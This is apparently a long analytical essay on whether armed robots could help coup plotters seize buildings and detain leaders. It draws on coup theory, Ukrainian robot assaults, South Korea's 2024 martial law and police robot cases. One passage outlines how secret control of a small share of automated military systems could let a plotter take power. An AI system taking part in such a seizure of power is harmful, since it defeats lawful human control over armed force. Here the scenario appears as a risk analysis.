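Loyalists might also fight harder against robots than against soldiers. Singh's officers were reluctant to lose their own men in a lost cause, and they would have the same worry when facing armed robots. But they were also reluctant to shoot fellow soldiers, and Odjidja thought this solidarity helped plotters take power. Destroying a robot kills nobody, so a plotter who replaces soldiers with machines loses some of the protection that has made small coups possible.

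Davidson has a different reply, which doesn't require overwhelming force. He suggested to Filan that in an automated military, secret control of 10% of the systems could be enough if designers had made the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis, because the plotter would not need to get their support. This works only if the remaining human units are too weak to matter or also stand aside. An army could also design its machines differently, for example to defend the lawful government when orders conflict, although somebody would have to specify which government is lawful.

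### Capozza's model

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, also treats coups as a coordination problem within the elite, but he gives force a larger role than Singh does. In his model, an actor's weight comes from arms, command and proximity, so a colonel with a tank battalion near the palace counts for far more than ten thousand sympathisers in another province. People who bring none of these add nothing, so he does not regard a mass mob as a small version of a coup.

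Armed robots near the palace would clearly give a plotter arms and proximity. Whether they would also give the plotter command depends on what command means. A plotter with obedient robots has more reliable control over weapons than most generals, but gains no authority over other armed people. If plenty of one of these can make up for a lack of another, robots matter more in Capozza's model than in Singh's, because in Capozza's they count even if they reveal nothing about anyone's consent.

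Capozza argues that fence-sitters have a reason to move early, because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters up to a point. In the example, if the plotters' threats raise *d* from 4 to 12, the officer's threshold falls to about 0.42, and the robots that had left him at 0.43 are now just enough for him to join. But purges have drawbacks, and Capozza thinks that a junta can become so feared that it is no longer worth joining. If even supporters expect to suffer, and *a* drops from 2 to −6 as a result, the threshold returns to 0.625.

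Capozza's other main claim is that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups reflects how much risk plotters will accept far more than it reflects the governments they attack. He thinks this is why the rate stays near one half even as coups become rarer. If he is right, robots that improved plotters' chances would lead to more attempts, perhaps without changing the share that succeed.

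Studies disagree about whether coups have become more likely to succeed. Baker and colleagues count 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with only failed ones, a success rate of 45%, and find that the rate has been fairly stable over time. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*, concludes that the rate has risen as coups have become less common, and suggests that plotters have learned from experience.

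The same data appear to contradict Capozza's claim that numbers add nothing, but they are hard to interpret. Of 82 coups with substantial popular participation, 71 (87%) succeeded, while none of the 198 that coders labelled conspiratorial did. The Cline Center, which supplied the data, has used the conspiracy label for plots that the authorities thwarted, so many of the 198 probably never reached the streets. In the popular coups, crowds may have come out because the coup was already winning.

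### Force, rank and grievance

Singh's critics mostly accept that expectations matter but disagree about where they come from. Hale, using Singh's figures, reports that almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by lower ranks. A captain could perhaps make up for his rank by buying robots if generals win because they command more troops, as Sutton suggests they might, but not if generals win because other officers believe them.

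Hale's account of Turkey supports another explanation. In 1980 the heads of the armed forces carried out a coup through the normal chain of command, so officers below them only had to follow orders as usual and did not have to guess what their colleagues would do. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) also treats coups by leading officers as a distinct type, and argues that most datasets wrongly combine them with coups from lower down. Part of the difference in success rates may therefore reflect two different kinds of event.

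Coups that divide the army are closer to what Singh describes. In 1960 a group of mostly middle-ranking Turkish officers overthrew the government against the wishes of the chief of the General Staff, while the general commanding the Third Army did not take a side until the last moment. In 1962 Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and seemed about to seize the presidential complex. He had enough force in the right place but could not convince the rest of the army that he had won. The chief of the General Staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war.

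Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology. In July 1944, German plotters told other officers that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours some believed it. But both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he lived. Once the radio announced that he had survived, even the plot's supporters began to desert it. This was arguably coordination too, since each officer was predicting what the others would do. But the predictions came from shared beliefs about Hitler that a display of troops was unlikely to change.

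Grievances may affect payoffs as well as expectations. In The Strategy Bridge, Rabinowitz suggests that plotters can make a convincing case only if soldiers or the public already consider the government illegitimate. Koehler (2026), in *The programmatic coup*, finds that leaders' ideological statements during a takeover create expectations about future policy, which in turn create winners and losers beyond the elite. An officer who expects to lose has a lower *a*. However, Good Authority's reviewer admits wrongly predicting that Lesotho was unlikely to have another coup, on the grounds that most of its citizens rejected military rule.

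Anderson objects that countries where bloodless coups are normal need a different analysis from countries like Chile, where the 1973 coup broke with a democratic tradition. One more term in the formula can account for this. Suppose an officer loses an extra amount *m* by joining a coup, whoever wins, because he would be breaking an oath he believes in. The threshold becomes (*b* + *c* + *m*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). The Ghanaian officers described an *m* close to zero. With *m* = 2, the threshold in the example rises to 0.75, and soldiers from several units no longer persuade him. With *m* = 6 it reaches 1, so he stays loyal even if he is nearly certain that the coup will win. Neither soldiers nor robots can persuade such an officer by making the coup look inevitable, so the plotters would have to bypass or overpower him.

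## Taking and holding buildings

To take and hold a building, a force has to get in, search the rooms, deal with the people inside, keep other people out, and stay. In the Spanish parliament, the same group of Tejero's civil guards could do all five tasks. Robots have mostly done them separately. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, where soldiers use robots to attack and defend trenches, dugouts and sometimes buildings.

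### Robot assaults in Ukraine

The first widely reported robot assault took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. On 20 December, a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said on television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions without infantry. He said the attack involved dozens of machines, including ground robots with machine guns, but did not give its date (Kyiv Independent, *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*). A newsletter account republished by the Kyiv Independent (2025) in February called it the first successful all-drone assault on Russian positions.

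The Wall Street Journal watched footage of the fighting, but Ukraine had supplied it. The Journal described fifty aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. After the fighting, the brigade sent people in to secure the position, and they found Russian corpses. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that operators steered the ground robots by hand throughout.

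In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only unmanned machines "for the first time in the history of this war". We Are The Mighty dates the statement to 13 April. Zelensky did not name the operation, and 404 Media thought Lyptsi fitted his description. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* instead links the announcement to an attack by the 3rd Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. The 2025 attack is more likely, because Zelensky said the Russians had surrendered, and the Journal reported no surrender at Lyptsi.

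The brigade published a video of the 2025 attack that July. An aerial drone bombed the Russian trench, a robot carrying explosives drove up and detonated, and the surviving defenders surrendered when more robots approached. The position had already withstood two assaults by neighbouring units, according to NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive*. Mykola Zinkevych, the officer who commanded the robots, said in LB.ua's *Вдалося імітувати атаку штурмової групи* (2026) that Ukrainian infantry occupied the position 15 minutes later without firing a shot. Zelensky's claim therefore describes the attack fairly but leaves out the infantry who occupied the position.

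In February 2026 Khartiia also used robots to attack a school in Kupiansk, where Russian soldiers were storing ammunition and had hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, described it in the Deccan Herald. His operators worked from a city far from the front and sent robots with rockets and explosives, which set off the ammunition. The school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. That may be a success for an army at war, but it would not help plotters who need a working ministry or a live minister.

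The largest reported robot assault seems to have failed. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) traces the story to Russian and pro-Russian channels, which showed footage of an attack near Lyman in late October 2026 and claimed that Russian drones had repelled all 28 robots. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had confirmed neither the number nor the outcome. Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, nevertheless calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind. He accepts that it probably failed but says the video does not show whether any robots got close enough to fight.

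A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If that rate had applied near Lyman, and each robot had succeeded or failed independently, the chance of all 28 failing would have been about 1 in 500. So if none of them arrived, something probably went wrong for the whole group at once. Early detection would explain it, and the Russian channels claim that this is what happened. Sending more robots does little to protect against a failure that affects all of them.

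### Forty-five days at a crossroads

On 23 December 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps announced that one tracked robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days without infantry (UNITED24 Media, *Ukrainian ground drone with machine gun defends frontline position solo*). This is the closest any documented robot has come to guarding a place for as long as a coup might require.

The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) places the operation in late 2025, while Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) places it in the summer. The summer date is probably right, because Zinkevych told LB.ua that the operation helped persuade his general to create a separate company for armed robots, NC13, in September 2025. The confusion may have arisen because his earlier platoon used the same name.

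All the accounts come from the unit, its corps or the manufacturer. The first press reports, such as Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, relied on the manufacturer's interview with the commander. Business Insider (2025) could not verify the location or date of the footage the corps released in December.

The robot's operator sat about 10 kilometres away and relied on aerial drones to spot Russian soldiers and know when to fire. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, the robot drove to the crossroads each day, withdrew to cover each evening, and needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. If this is accurate, the robot did not guard its position continuously, but it made the crossroads too dangerous for the Russians to use, which was all its commander needed. That would not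 be enough to hold a ministry, where the staff could lock out a guard that left every evening.

| Operation | Date | Source of the claim | Outside confirmation | When people entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi | December 2024 | Khartiia Brigade | The Wall Street Journal watched footage from Ukraine | After the fighting, to secure the position |
| The crossroads | Probably summer 2025 | The unit, its corps and the manufacturer | Business Insider could not verify the footage | Never during the 45 days, by the unit's account |
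| Trench in the Kharkiv region | Summer 2025 | 3rd Assault Brigade | No independent check reported | 15 minutes later |
| School in Kupiansk | February 2026 | The officer who planned it | No independent check reported | No report that anyone did; the building collapsed |
| 28 robots near Lyman | Late October 2026 | Russian and pro-Russian channels | Number and outcome unconfirmed on 6 November | Unknown |

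### Supply runs, and the plan to replace a third of the troops

Armed robots are a small part of Ukraine's ground robot fleet. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 ground robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The monthly figures add up to 111,377 missions, all of which the ministry describes as logistics or evacuation. The count rose to 31,398 in October, and the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) calls the vast majority of those missions simple logistics runs.

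The ministry does not separate supply runs from evacuations, but figures from the Third Army Corps allow a rough estimate. According to Censor.NET's *Biletskyi*, the corps's robots made about 20,000 runs in its first year and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers. If each wounded soldier took one run, about 3% of the runs were evacuations. If the share was the same across the army, about 108,000 of the 111,377 missions would have been supply runs.

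The ministry counted 9,072 missions in March, all of them logistics and evacuation. The Deccan Herald reports that the army carried out more than 9,000 missions that month with robots that carried explosives, machine guns or other weapons, but it almost certainly misdescribed the same number. Assaults are far rarer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts them in the dozens. NC13, which specialises in attacks, claims somewhat more. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) reports more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months, plus 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines.

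Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi commanded the Third Army Corps until the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reported in September that the corps wanted robots to replace around a third of its frontline troops by the end of the year. According to the Lowy Institute, Biletskyi thought the reduction in infantry could eventually reach 80%. He has since taken over a larger group of forces, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine appoints new commander of Third Army Corps* names Dmytro Rohoziuk as his successor.

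RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots will mostly support infantry for the foreseeable future. They get stuck on obstacles that soldiers can climb, they depend on control links that can fail, and their autonomy is mostly limited to specific tasks such as marking enemy positions. The Atlantic Council says that when small groups of Russian soldiers slip into a town, Ukraine still needs its own soldiers to clear and hold the streets.

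Biletskyi and his critics could all be right, because a corps whose robots carry the ammunition can send fewer people to the front even if none of those robots can search a house. Robots can also replace soldiers in some attacks. Zinkevych told Tucha that destroying a dugout takes either up to eight soldiers or two exploding robots. But RAND notes that remote operation does not drastically reduce the total number of people an army needs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots* reports that Khartiia, which carried out the operation, said dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics had supported the machines. Biletskyi wants fewer soldiers within range of Russian drones. Moving operators to a distant city achieves that, but it does not reduce the number of people who could refuse orders, which is what a plotter would want.

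After the RAND and Atlantic Council articles appeared, Ukraine revealed Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near Lyman in which the corps used robots much more widely. Even there, the robots worked alongside infantry and traditional weapons, according to Ryan (2026), who thinks that robots are transforming land combat. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands the ground robots of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, expected in 2023 that remotely controlled gun turrets would replace the infantryman. In 24 Канал's *Ми починали фактично з нуля, зараз у нас колосальний розвиток* (2026), he says that he was wrong, at least so far.

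### Stairs, doors and lost signals

Most ground robots in Ukraine have wheels or tracks, which are cheap and easy to repair but bad at stairs and rubble. Reuters, reporting from NC13's command centre, writes that the robots cannot clear a building or a trench the way an infantry team can. The head of a Ukrainian foundation told the Lowy Institute that future trenches will need to be wider and smoother so that robots can move through them safely.

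Robots can move through a government building more easily than a trench because it has flat floors, wide corridors and often ramps. Legged robots can also use the stairs. In March 2024 the Massachusetts State Police sent a four-legged robot called Roscoe into a house in Barnstable where an armed man had barricaded himself. According to the police, Roscoe searched the two main floors and then went down to the basement, where the man knocked it over. When it got up and started to climb the stairs, he knocked it over again and shot it, and the operator lost the connection. The police arrested him later. The robot succeeded in finding him before an officer had to, but it could not make him come out.

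Closed doors are harder for robots than stairs, though some can open them. In 2018 the manufacturer Boston Dynamics released videos of a four-legged robot that turned a door handle with a mechanical arm, even while a man pushed it away with a hockey stick. The door was not locked or blocked with furniture. RAND's warning about such demonstrations applies here because a controlled setting is very different from a place where people are trying to stop the machine for good.

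Small aerial drones can avoid the stairs and enter through a broken window. In Gaza, Israeli troops have used them, along with robots and dogs that carry cameras, to look inside buildings and tunnels before soldiers go in. Such a drone can find people in a room but cannot hold the room, because its battery lasts for minutes and it has no hands. Israeli forces have also sent remotely driven armoured vehicles full of explosives into built-up areas but, as in Kupiansk, these destroy buildings rather than occupy them.

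Walls and basements also weaken radio signals. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem, but it limits the robot's range and can snag or break. The alternative is a robot that navigates by itself. According to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without anyone steering it. Ukrainian soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand, and the robot used cameras and sensors to detect obstacles on the way. A plotter might also be able to get a scan of a parliament building, since many are open to visitors. But the scan would not show furniture that staff had piled up that night to block the way, and a robot that detected the barricade would still have to get past it.

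The robot at the crossroads had another advantage that it would lose indoors. A ground robot's camera sits close to the floor, but this robot's operator could also use drones overhead to see where the Russians were. Drones overhead can't see through a roof, so plotters would need a camera in every corridor, or control of the building's own cameras, to get the same warning.

### Telling occupants apart

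Ukrainian software can pick out vehicles and infantry at an average range of about a kilometre, according to the study that The Decoder describes. Those categories are often enough on a battlefield, because an infantryman in a Russian trench is almost certainly an enemy. In a ministry, a robot would have to distinguish between a cleaner, a bodyguard and a minister, who may all be wearing dark jackets. Recognising a famous face is probably the easiest part. It is harder to judge whether a man reaching into his jacket wants a phone or a gun, or whether an official who says he supports the takeover is lying.

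Soldiers get this wrong too. In December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors and were approaching under a white flag. The army's inquiry found that soldiers had heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building days earlier and had taken them for a trap. A camera on an army dog had also recorded the hostages' voices five days before they died, but nobody examined the recording until after their deaths. The failure was in interpreting the voices, not in detecting them. Better software might have flagged the Hebrew sooner, but it would still have had to determine whether the voices were bait.

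Police in Dallas avoided this problem in July 2016 because they already knew who was in the room. A gunman who had killed five officers was holding out in a college building, and after hours of negotiation the police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed him. The officers, rather than the robot, had identified the man, judged him a continuing danger and decided to kill him.

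Ukrainian officials insist that a soldier must stay in control of decisions about whom to kill. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that it would be very dangerous to let ground robots make these decisions in areas where children and elderly people still live. A plotter may not share this concern, but he has a practical reason to be cautious, because officers who have not yet chosen a side may turn against him if a machine shoots a popular legislator by mistake.

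### The National Assembly in Seoul, December 2024

South Korea offers a recent example of soldiers entering an occupied building. Shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Under the constitution, the National Assembly could end it if at least 151 of its 300 members voted to do so, so the outcome depended on whether that many could meet and vote. Helicopters began landing special forces on the Assembly's grounds just before midnight. The Assembly's secretariat later counted about 280 soldiers.

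Legislative aides had blocked the doors with furniture, and they sprayed fire extinguishers at soldiers who had broken windows to get in. Outside, an opposition spokeswoman, Ahn Gwi-ryeong, grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle, and he pulled away without firing. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted the decree before dawn.

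The commander of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he understood this to mean the lawmakers and did not carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his superior, and that he told reinforcements to wait before a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Both officers had reason to emphasise their restraint, since investigators were examining what the army had done. But their accounts fit the Constitutional Court's ruling that removed Yoon in April 2025, which attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

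Robots would probably have had more trouble getting in. A barricade that delayed special forces would stop most wheeled machines, and powder from a fire extinguisher can blind a camera as well as a person. If Ahn had grabbed the gun on a remotely operated robot, the operator could have waited for her to let go, driven off with her still holding on, or fired. The soldier could respond more gently because he could feel how hard she was pulling and twist free.

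The order to drag out the lawmakers is the strongest example for those who fear obedient machines because, if Kwak's account is true, Yoon needed the cooperation of an officer who would not give it. Teleoperated robots would still have required cooperation from their operators, while fully autonomous ones would have removed the need for it. But none of the machines in Ukraine, Gaza or police service has shown that it can take hold of a struggling adult and carry him down a staircase alive. Such machines could not have carried out Yoon's order, and he would have been left with threatening the lawmakers or shooting them.

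Threats from robots might have worked on some of the lawmakers. They knew that the soldiers outside were South Koreans who would hesitate to fire, and they could not have assumed this about a machine. Yet many had climbed a fence to get in, and some were broadcasting live from their phones. Killing them on camera might have emptied the chamber, but it would also have shown the rest of the army that the president could no longer get his way without a massacre.

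Machines could have made more difference earlier in the evening. Police had closed the gates, but for a while they let lawmakers and staff through, and others climbed over the fence. The vote needed 151 members and 190 voted, so it would have failed if forty of them had been stuck outside. A machine that blocks everyone does not have to recognise people, lift them or understand the law, and it would block even legislators with passes. It could still have been in the wrong place when somebody climbed the fence. A parliament could reduce the risk of its members being shut out by giving them a lawful way to meet or vote elsewhere in an emergency.

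Cho's decision at the bridge is another moment when autonomy would have mattered, because a convoy of autonomous vehicles would have kept going unless its commander stopped it. But more machines outside the Assembly would not have solved the problem inside, where soldiers already had enough weapons to stop the vote and did not use them.

### From a trench to an occupied office building

In Ukraine, remotely operated machines have forced armed soldiers out of a fortified position, and one gun with a distant operator has kept people off a piece of open ground for weeks. Plotters would have some advantages that Ukrainian units lack. On the first night of a coup, the streets of a capital are unlikely to be full of hostile drones, and the distances are short. Most of the people in a ministry are unarmed, and many would probably leave if an armed machine came through the door.

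But a force attacking a trench can treat everyone inside as an enemy, and can destroy the trench if it cannot take it. Plotters want a building intact so that they can govern from it, and they want at least some of its occupants alive and cooperative. If Singh is right that holding a parliament is mainly symbolic, they also want people to see who controls it, and a ruin surrounded by robots would not look like an orderly transfer of power.

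In the Kharkiv region, infantry arrived 15 minutes after the surrender. The delay was safe because the defenders were dead or had given up. In an office building with several hundred rooms, the work would only be starting after a surrender. Somebody would have to open each door, coax out anyone hiding, and work out which of them could restart the computers.

The evidence best supports a narrower use of machines, keeping people out of a building that is already empty. For now, plotters would still have to send people to search the building first to make sure it was empty.

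## Detaining leaders

Machines that keep a president out of his office do not remove him from power. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Erdoğan still appealed to the public through an aide's phone. Matthews found that plotters do better when they detain the leader. Killing him would also silence him, and the Dallas police have already killed a man with a robot. Detention is much harder for a machine, because the captors must keep the leader alive in a place they control for days or even years.

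### The parts of a detention

A detention has six parts, and machines are at a different stage in each.

| Part of the detention | What machines do today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching him | Done with an operator, on open ground and in some buildings | A way past guards and locked or blocked doors |
| Recognising him | Done without an operator when a camera has a clear view of his face | Certainty when he hides his face or uses a double |
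| Restraining him without serious injury | Not done | Hands that can hold a struggling adult |
| Moving him | Done with an operator if he climbs on or walks | A way to load and carry someone who refuses |
| Keeping him alive | Not done, apart from monitoring | Feeding, medicine, treatment |
| Keeping him out of contact | Partly done without an operator, by locks, cameras and signal blocking | Searching him and his room for a phone |

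Restraining a captive is the part of detention that robots are furthest from being able to do, and closing that gap depends on progress in robot hands. Even people find it difficult when they don't want to hurt the captive. In August 2025 prosecutors twice tried to bring South Korea's former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, out of his prison cell for questioning. Yoon, who was unarmed and in his sixties, lay on the floor in his underwear the first time and refused to get up. The second time, officers tried to move him by force but gave up for fear of injuring him.

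Keeping a captive out of contact is the one part of detaining a leader that a machine might do better than a person. In April 2002, Venezuelan officers detained President Hugo Chávez and announced that he had resigned. He wrote a note denying it, and a soldier at the base where they were holding him smuggled it out. Chávez was back in the palace about two days after his removal. A robot guard would not have carried the note. Guards of any kind are little use, though, if the captive can reach the outside world without their help. About a week after soldiers in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023, The Washington Post published an article in which he called himself a hostage.

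### Surrenders to robots in Ukraine

Robots have come closest to detaining people in the war in Ukraine, where three Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. The robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, released a video of the soldiers. According to Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive* (2026), the men approached the robot one by one, took off their gear and lay down on the ground. The article calls the robot autonomous, but the Lowy Institute describes it as remotely piloted. The Lowy Institute's description is more likely to be correct, since Ukrainian soldiers normally steer armed robots.

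It is unclear who took the three men into custody. Oleg Fedoryshyn, DevDroid's head of research and development, told Business Insider in *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) that army units do not give manufacturers the full details of an operation. He suspected that soldiers were nearby and drones were overhead.

Other cases are better documented, and in all of them people took the prisoners. When the 3rd Assault Brigade captured a trench in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025, the defenders held up a cardboard sign to signal their surrender. In *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* (Melkozerova, 2026), the officer in charge said that aerial drones escorted two Russians to the nearest Ukrainian position, where soldiers took them prisoner. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported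 that the brigade had already called this the first surrender to ground robots in history, so the men near Lyman were probably not the first to surrender to ground robots.

Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers surrendered after hearing a machine gun nearby, not knowing it was mounted on a robot. An officer told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot covered the men with their weapons and led them into captivity (*Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*, 2026). The robot frightened the Russians no more than a hidden machine gunner would have, and perhaps less than it would have if they had seen it.

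Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that what he called unmanned units led more than 100 Russians to surrender that winter. Khomenko's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports that these were mainly units flying aerial drones, whose operators kept the men in sight and guided them until ground forces could take them into custody. The figure is a wartime claim, and it doesn't show how many soldiers ran, hid or shot at a drone instead.

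A robot has also transported a captive. Fighters from Ukraine's security service loaded a Russian prisoner onto an armed ground robot, which carried him away from the front to other fighters from the same service (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot*, 2026). The robot replaced the escort on a dangerous road, but people still loaded the prisoner and received him at the other end.

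People guarded the prisoners after the largest reported surrender too. Ukraine says an operation with robots and explosive-laden armoured vehicles led to the capture of more than 250 Russians in the autumn of 2026. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video in which Ukrainian soldiers closely guard dozens of them as they walk through a forest in single file, then line them up for a roll call. CNN could not verify the video or the number.

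### Why a willing captive is different

Some of those prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass and drinking from puddles. A soldier in that state has a strong reason to surrender, and he does most of the physical work himself by coming out of cover, putting down his rifle and walking where the drone leads him. According to 404 Media, a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live" let Russian soldiers make an appointment by text to surrender, then follow a drone out of the fighting.

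A president who does not want to go will not cooperate. He would lose his office, his guards may protect him, and loyalist units may arrive if he holds out for a few hours. He may also know that the plotters need him alive, which makes a threat to kill him less credible. If they want his signature, they cannot shoot him for walking out of the room. Ukraine, by contrast, values prisoners because it can exchange them for its own soldiers, but it does not need any particular one, so a Russian soldier who runs from a drone has good reason to think it will attack.

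The president's guards are a separate problem. Khomenko mentions a report that Russian commanders fired on one of their own men as he tried to surrender. Bodyguards would presumably shoot at the robot, and they could move the president elsewhere while it was stuck at a door.

Ukraine's army is among the most experienced in the world with combat robots, but its soldiers still go in to capture enemies who stay hidden. Khomenko reports in *Ukrainian Commanders Personally Storm Building, Capture Russian Infiltrators in Lyman* that a battalion commander and two other officers led an operation to capture a team of Russian infiltrators in Lyman, in the same month as the surrender near the town.

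### Police robots and barricaded suspects

Arresting a man who has barricaded himself in a house is closer to detaining a leader who resists. Police also want to take him alive if they can. They mostly use robots to look for him, talk to him or make the room unbearable, and officers make the arrest.

The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Case Report from the Field* describes how a robot and people divided the work of an arrest. A small tracked robot went in through the front door and found the suspect, who pointed a handgun at it. The police spoke to him through the robot and persuaded him to surrender. He walked out with his hands on his head while armed officers covered him. They handcuffed and searched him, and a doctor examined the cuts on his face. The robot did the most dangerous part, and it didn't need hands because the suspect agreed to come out.

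A robot came closer to restraining someone by force in Lubbock, Texas, in 2024. A man in a hotel room threw what looked like a sheet over a bomb-squad robot to stop it firing tear gas. Counter-IED Report's *Texas* describes how the operator shook off the sheet and filled the room with gas. When the man crawled out through the broken window, the operator drove the robot on top of him and held him there until officers could take him. But driving a heavy machine onto someone can badly injure them, and it worked because the man was already on the ground and choking on gas.

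In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, attached a magnet to a drone, flew it into a garage and pulled a knife out of a man's hand. In *Robot Police Officers*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called it a small step towards robot police, but readers of his blog objected that the man had not moved at all. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that deputies thought he was playing dead or lying in wait, while Bindman, who covered the case for SFGate, described him as apparently unconscious. He had taken drugs, and after he came round a police dog seized him. He needed treatment for the bite. So the drone only had to take a knife from a hand that wasn't gripping it, and the deputies used a dog when they needed force to detain him.

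Suspects also disable the machines. The man who shot the robot dog Roscoe in Massachusetts hit it three times and surrendered only after police put tear gas into the house, according to WHDH, a Boston television station. A man in Sacramento County shot down a drone before deputies detained him (CBS News, *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*). In Greensboro, North Carolina, police fired tear gas into an apartment 24 times over nine hours and then sent in a robot. The robot became disabled, so officers went in and found the man hiding in a room, according to Law Officer.

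Police departments have good reason to publicise the cases in which a robot helped, and nobody has counted the cases in which one did not. Even in these favourable examples, no robot handcuffed anyone. Each suspect was also alone, whereas a head of state has trained guards.

### Two attempts to arrest President Yoon

The arrest of South Korean President Yoon in January 2025 shows how much a guard force matters. Parliament had impeached him for declaring martial law, and a court had issued a warrant, so the people who came to arrest him were acting lawfully. Coup plotters would have no warrant to show the guards, but they would face the same physical task of getting past them to detain the leader.

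On 3 January, roughly 150 investigators and police went to his official residence, and some of them entered the grounds. The agency leading the attempt said more than 200 guards and soldiers formed a human wall in front of them. The investigators left after about five and a half hours, saying they feared for their people's safety.

On 15 January they came back with about 3,000 police, roughly twenty times as many as before. Officers climbed over or went around the buses blocking the way, and this time most of the guards did not resist. Yoon left in a motorcade at about 10:30 a.m. He said in a recorded message that he considered the investigation illegal but was cooperating to prevent bloodshed.

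The number of police explains only part of the change. Between the two attempts, the head of the guard service resigned and went to the police for questioning. Investigators warned the guards that anyone who obstructed the warrant could face prosecution and lose his pension, and told them they would not suffer for refusing an unlawful order to block it. For an officer facing the choice described earlier, this made it riskier to back the losing side and safer to leave it. Each guard could also see 3,000 police outside and guess what his colleagues would conclude from them.

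Robots could have replaced some of the 3,000 officers. Many were there to control the surrounding streets and make resistance look pointless, and a large number of machines might have deterred resistance just as well. Robots would have had more difficulty with a human wall, because officers can pull apart people with linked arms one at a time, while a vehicle that drives into them breaks bones.

If robots had been guarding Yoon, the warrant might have failed again. Threats about pensions and the sight of so many police would have had no effect on robots programmed to obey the president. The police would have had to destroy or disable them, or find someone with the authority to switch them off. Robots might therefore help a leader who refuses to leave office, even though they cannot yet arrest one.

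### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. It was the most technologically advanced attempt yet to take a guarded leader alive, though it was a foreign raid and not a coup. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 150 aircraft took part, including many remotely piloted drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said nearly 200 Americans went into the city.

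The United States has the world's most expensive military, and it had drones overhead and months to prepare, but it still sent people to seize Maduro. President Trump said afterwards that Maduro had tried to reach a reinforced room but had not managed to shut its door. If so, the capture depended on soldiers reaching him inside a building within moments and stopping him without killing him.

Hegseth's figure of nearly 200 people is not directly comparable with the 3,000 in Seoul, because it leaves out the aircrews, planners and intelligence officers who made the raid possible, while the Korean figure includes police who stood in the street. The Americans also used lethal force, which the Korean police avoided. Cuba said that 32 of its personnel died in the raid, and Venezuelan officials put total deaths at around 100. The United States reported injuries but no deaths among its forces.

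Plotters would find it hard to copy the Americans' use of violence to make up for small numbers, because plotters would have to govern alongside the comrades of the guards they killed. Officers who have not chosen a side may have friends in the presidential guard, and a massacre at the residence would give them a reason to fight the plotters.

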